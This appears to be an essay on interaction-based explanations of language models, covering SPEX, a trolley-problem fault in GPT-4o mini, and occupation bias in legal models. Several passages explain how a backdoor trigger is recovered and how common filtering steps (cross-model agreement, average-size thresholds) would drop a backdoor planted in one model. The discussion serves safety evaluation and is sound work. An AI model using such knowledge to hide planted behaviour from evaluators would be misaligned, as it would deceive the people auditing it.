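Kang and colleagues explained a known reasoning fault in GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. Pulling the lever would achieve nothing and might strain whoever pulled it. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false.

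The researchers then explained the score for "true". Shapley values gave both occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", and the researchers suggested that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This shows that a sparse explanation can keep a term relevant to a fault. But the researchers already knew about the fault and explained a prompt that triggered it. A follow-up experiment could replace the four words with less familiar ones and test whether the model answers correctly.

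Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX with human labels on HotpotQA, where people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. They calculated the fraction of labelled sentences in each of the ten strongest interactions, then averaged those fractions. SPEX scored higher than two other interaction methods. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction SPEX found contained exactly the three labelled sentences.

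That score is a weak test for omissions. With three labelled sentences, the highest possible score is 0.925, because only seven different interactions can consist entirely of labelled sentences. An explanation that never includes one of the three can still score 0.77. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* identifies this overlap with human labels as the way SPEX was grounded in existing knowledge. The labels are also a weak basis for a safety evaluation because they mark what the model should use, and a hidden fault may involve sentences that nobody thought to label.

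Backdoor research provides evidence for a simpler kind of explanation. *Mudjacking* (2024), a method for repairing backdoored models, starts with a misclassified input and a reference input. It scores each pixel or word by its influence on the difference between the model's internal representations of the two inputs, then groups the highest-scoring ones and treats them as the trigger. This approach needs no interactions, but someone must first find an input that activates the backdoor.

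*Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) tests more directly how interactions are selected, using models trained on synthetic data with known pairs. In some of the data, each variable had a separate effect, so there were no interactions. A rule that judged pairs relative to one another still kept an average of 16, 146 and 403 pairs from a neural network with 10, 30 and 50 variables respectively, about a third of all possible pairs. Also requiring a minimum absolute size solved the problem, and on another set of test functions it changed the results only for weak pairs.

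The usual salience threshold of 5% of the largest effect has the same weakness, since it always keeps at least one term, however small. But a minimum size based on average strength could remove a rare behaviour. For example, if a pair had an effect of 10 on one input in 10,000 and the predictions had a variance of 4, the pair would account for only about 0.25% of that variance.

The method also keeps an interaction only if a second, separately trained model reproduces it. This removes patterns that only one model learned, which improves accuracy when the goal is to learn about the data, but it would also remove a backdoor planted in one model. The same objection applies to keeping only the interactions that several networks share, as Chen and colleagues do, because a safety evaluator may be more interested in interactions that the other networks lack.

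A test that plants a behaviour in a network should also confirm that the network learned it. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses a suitable two-level design. It first applies the explanation method to the true function, so any error must come from the method, and then to random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to noisy samples of that function. Without the first level, an interaction missing from the explanation could mean either that the model never learned it or that the method missed it.

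For ten parts, an interaction version of this test would need only 1,024 runs per input. The researcher could plant behaviours that require two, five or eight parts, compute all the interactions, and apply each published method of shortening the explanation. Comparing the results with those from a copy of the network without the planted behaviours would show which interactions were already there. A threshold of 5% of the largest effect would probably keep a single AND effect large enough to reverse a decision, provided no other effect was more than 20 times as large. Filtering interactions by order or deleting them based on average error seems much more likely to remove it.

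### Faults in legal judgments

The legal study shows how retained interactions can expose a problem behind a correct answer. For each case, two senior legal experts chose ten phrases. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then labelled every phrase by majority vote:

- Relevant phrases directly support the judgment.
- Irrelevant phrases, such as the time of day, do not.
- Forbidden phrases could mislead the model, for example because they describe another person's actions.

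An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. The researchers divided each OR effect equally among its phrases and counted only the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. They tested 100 cases per task and concluded that over half the interactions were unreliable, even though the models' judgments could be correct.

In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM-7B-Instruct, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly gave "Assault" as the charge against Andy. These single-phrase effects contributed to its score:

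| Phrase | Person responsible | Effect on "Assault" |
|---|---|---|
| slightly injured | Andy | 0.47 |
| bit | Andy | 0.33 |
| with a shovel | Bob | 0.93 |
| injuring | Bob | 0.19 |
| death | Bob | −1.04 |

The three effects from Bob's actions are large but nearly cancel, adding up to only 0.08. Neither a test of the final answer nor their combined effect on the full input would reveal them. They could matter in a similar case that mentions the shovel but not the death.

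Only 41.5% of the total effect size in this case counted as reliable. That percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on how the phrases are labelled. This case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases, so only 60 of the 1,023 possible AND interactions, or 6%, can count as reliable. In another case, with four relevant and six irrelevant phrases, 94% of the possible interactions can. SaulLM's score of 76.9% in that case therefore doesn't show that it reasoned better.

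The rule may also penalise good reasoning. To charge Andy with assault rather than a killing, a model has to recognise that Bob caused the death. An interaction between "with a shovel" and "death" might represent that, but the rule classes it as unreliable because both phrases are forbidden. The large individual effects are therefore better evidence of a fault than the overall percentage.

A second case showed a bias related to the victim's occupation. Two men with a knife robbed Andy, a judge, on his way home. SaulLM gave the charge as "Robbery", and the words "a judge" added 0.19 to its score. When the researchers made Andy a volunteer, the answer changed to "Not mentioned". It also changed when he was a programmer, but not when he was a lawyer or a policeman. The interaction among the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer.

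That interaction is reliable under the study's own rule, because "belongings" is a relevant phrase and none of the three is forbidden. The reliable share stayed between about 81% and 84% as the occupation changed. This summary measure therefore barely reflected a bias that changed the answer, though the bias was visible in the individual interactions and the new answers.

This case also shows that scope matters. The researchers had added occupations to some cases to look for bias, and they included the occupation among the ten phrases. If they had left it in the background, none of the interactions would have contained it. Masking "a judge" would also not have been enough to predict the answer for a volunteer, because that is a different input. The interactions helped locate the words involved, but the researchers found the changed answer by running the model again with a new occupation,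 which requires no interaction explanation.

The study evaluates the salient interactions but does not determine what the others contain. In the assault case with six irrelevant phrases, the 50 strongest interactions in SaulLM had an average size of 0.078, compared with 0.005 for the other 1,998. The 50 therefore had a total size of 3.9 and the others about 10, so most of the total effect size was in the weaker interactions. The same was true of BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model, where the totals were 2.4 and 8.

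How much the weaker effects matter depends on how far they cancel out. If the 1,998 weaker effects in SaulLM had random signs, their typical sum on the full input would be at least 0.2, which is larger than the 0.07 for "anger" that the researchers highlighted as a fault. If most had the same sign, the sum could be many times larger. Reporting the residual would show how far they cancel, and it would need no new runs because the researchers had already recorded the output on every masked input.

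### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also leave an error, but inside the network. They approximate its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, as sums of a few learned features. Researchers can measure how much the error matters by replacing the activations with the approximation, running the remaining layers and comparing the outputs. A small error in the activations may change the output a lot if the later layers are sensitive to it. The residual of an interaction explanation is already in output units, so an error of 0.1 in the log-odds cannot grow in this way. But an interaction explanation covers only the masked versions of one input, while an autoencoder can process any input. The effect of an autoencoder's error on behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how large an interaction residual should be allowed to be.

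### Checks an evaluator can make

Evaluators should report the largest error alongside the average and state which masks they tested. The tests should always include the unmasked input and preferably every version with one part masked. If the evaluators sampled the other masks, the largest error they found is a lower bound on the true maximum.

The score should represent the behaviour of concern. For a model that should refuse certain requests, the log-odds of refusing is more useful than the perplexity of one particular refusal. One run of the network gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a single token decides the outcome, an evaluator who saves these probabilities can explain several outcomes, including the total probability of a group of unacceptable ones, without running the network again.

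The masks with the largest residuals can show what the explanation lacks. In the three-part example, keeping only the effects on {1} and {1,2} leaves errors of 0.1 and 0.3, which occur only when parts 2 and 3 are both present. An evaluator comparing these masks would immediately find the pair {2,3}. For text, reading the masked versions may also reveal that a large error comes from a meaningless fragment that will never occur in use.

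There is also an inexpensive test for a specific part. If the explanation uses only exact AND terms, comparing the residuals with and without part i gives

e(N) − e(N∖{i}) = the sum of the dropped interactions that contain i

This works because masking part i switches off exactly the interactions that contain it. In the example, the result is 0.2 for part 1 and 0.3 for each of the other two. If part i were an occupation or a name, the same check would show whether the dropped terms contain a bias that the retained terms do not. For OR terms, the evaluator can compare e({i}) with e(∅) instead. A result near zero is weaker evidence, because dropped effects that contain i may cancel on these masks.

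To look for more general structure, the evaluator can fit a simple model to the residuals on half of the tested masks and use it to predict the residuals on the other half. The model's inputs could be single parts, pairs of parts and the number of parts in place, which would help it detect a smooth trend such as saturation. If the model predicts well, the explanation has left out a regular pattern. Even if it doesn't, the residual may contain an interaction among many parts that was active on only one or two of the tested masks.

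A term's absence from one AND-OR extraction is weak evidence that the network lacks the corresponding behaviour, because the result can depend heavily on the extraction's starting values. The evaluator can test a suspected combination directly by running the network with every subset of its parts masked. This takes 2^k runs for k parts and does not depend on the AND-OR split.
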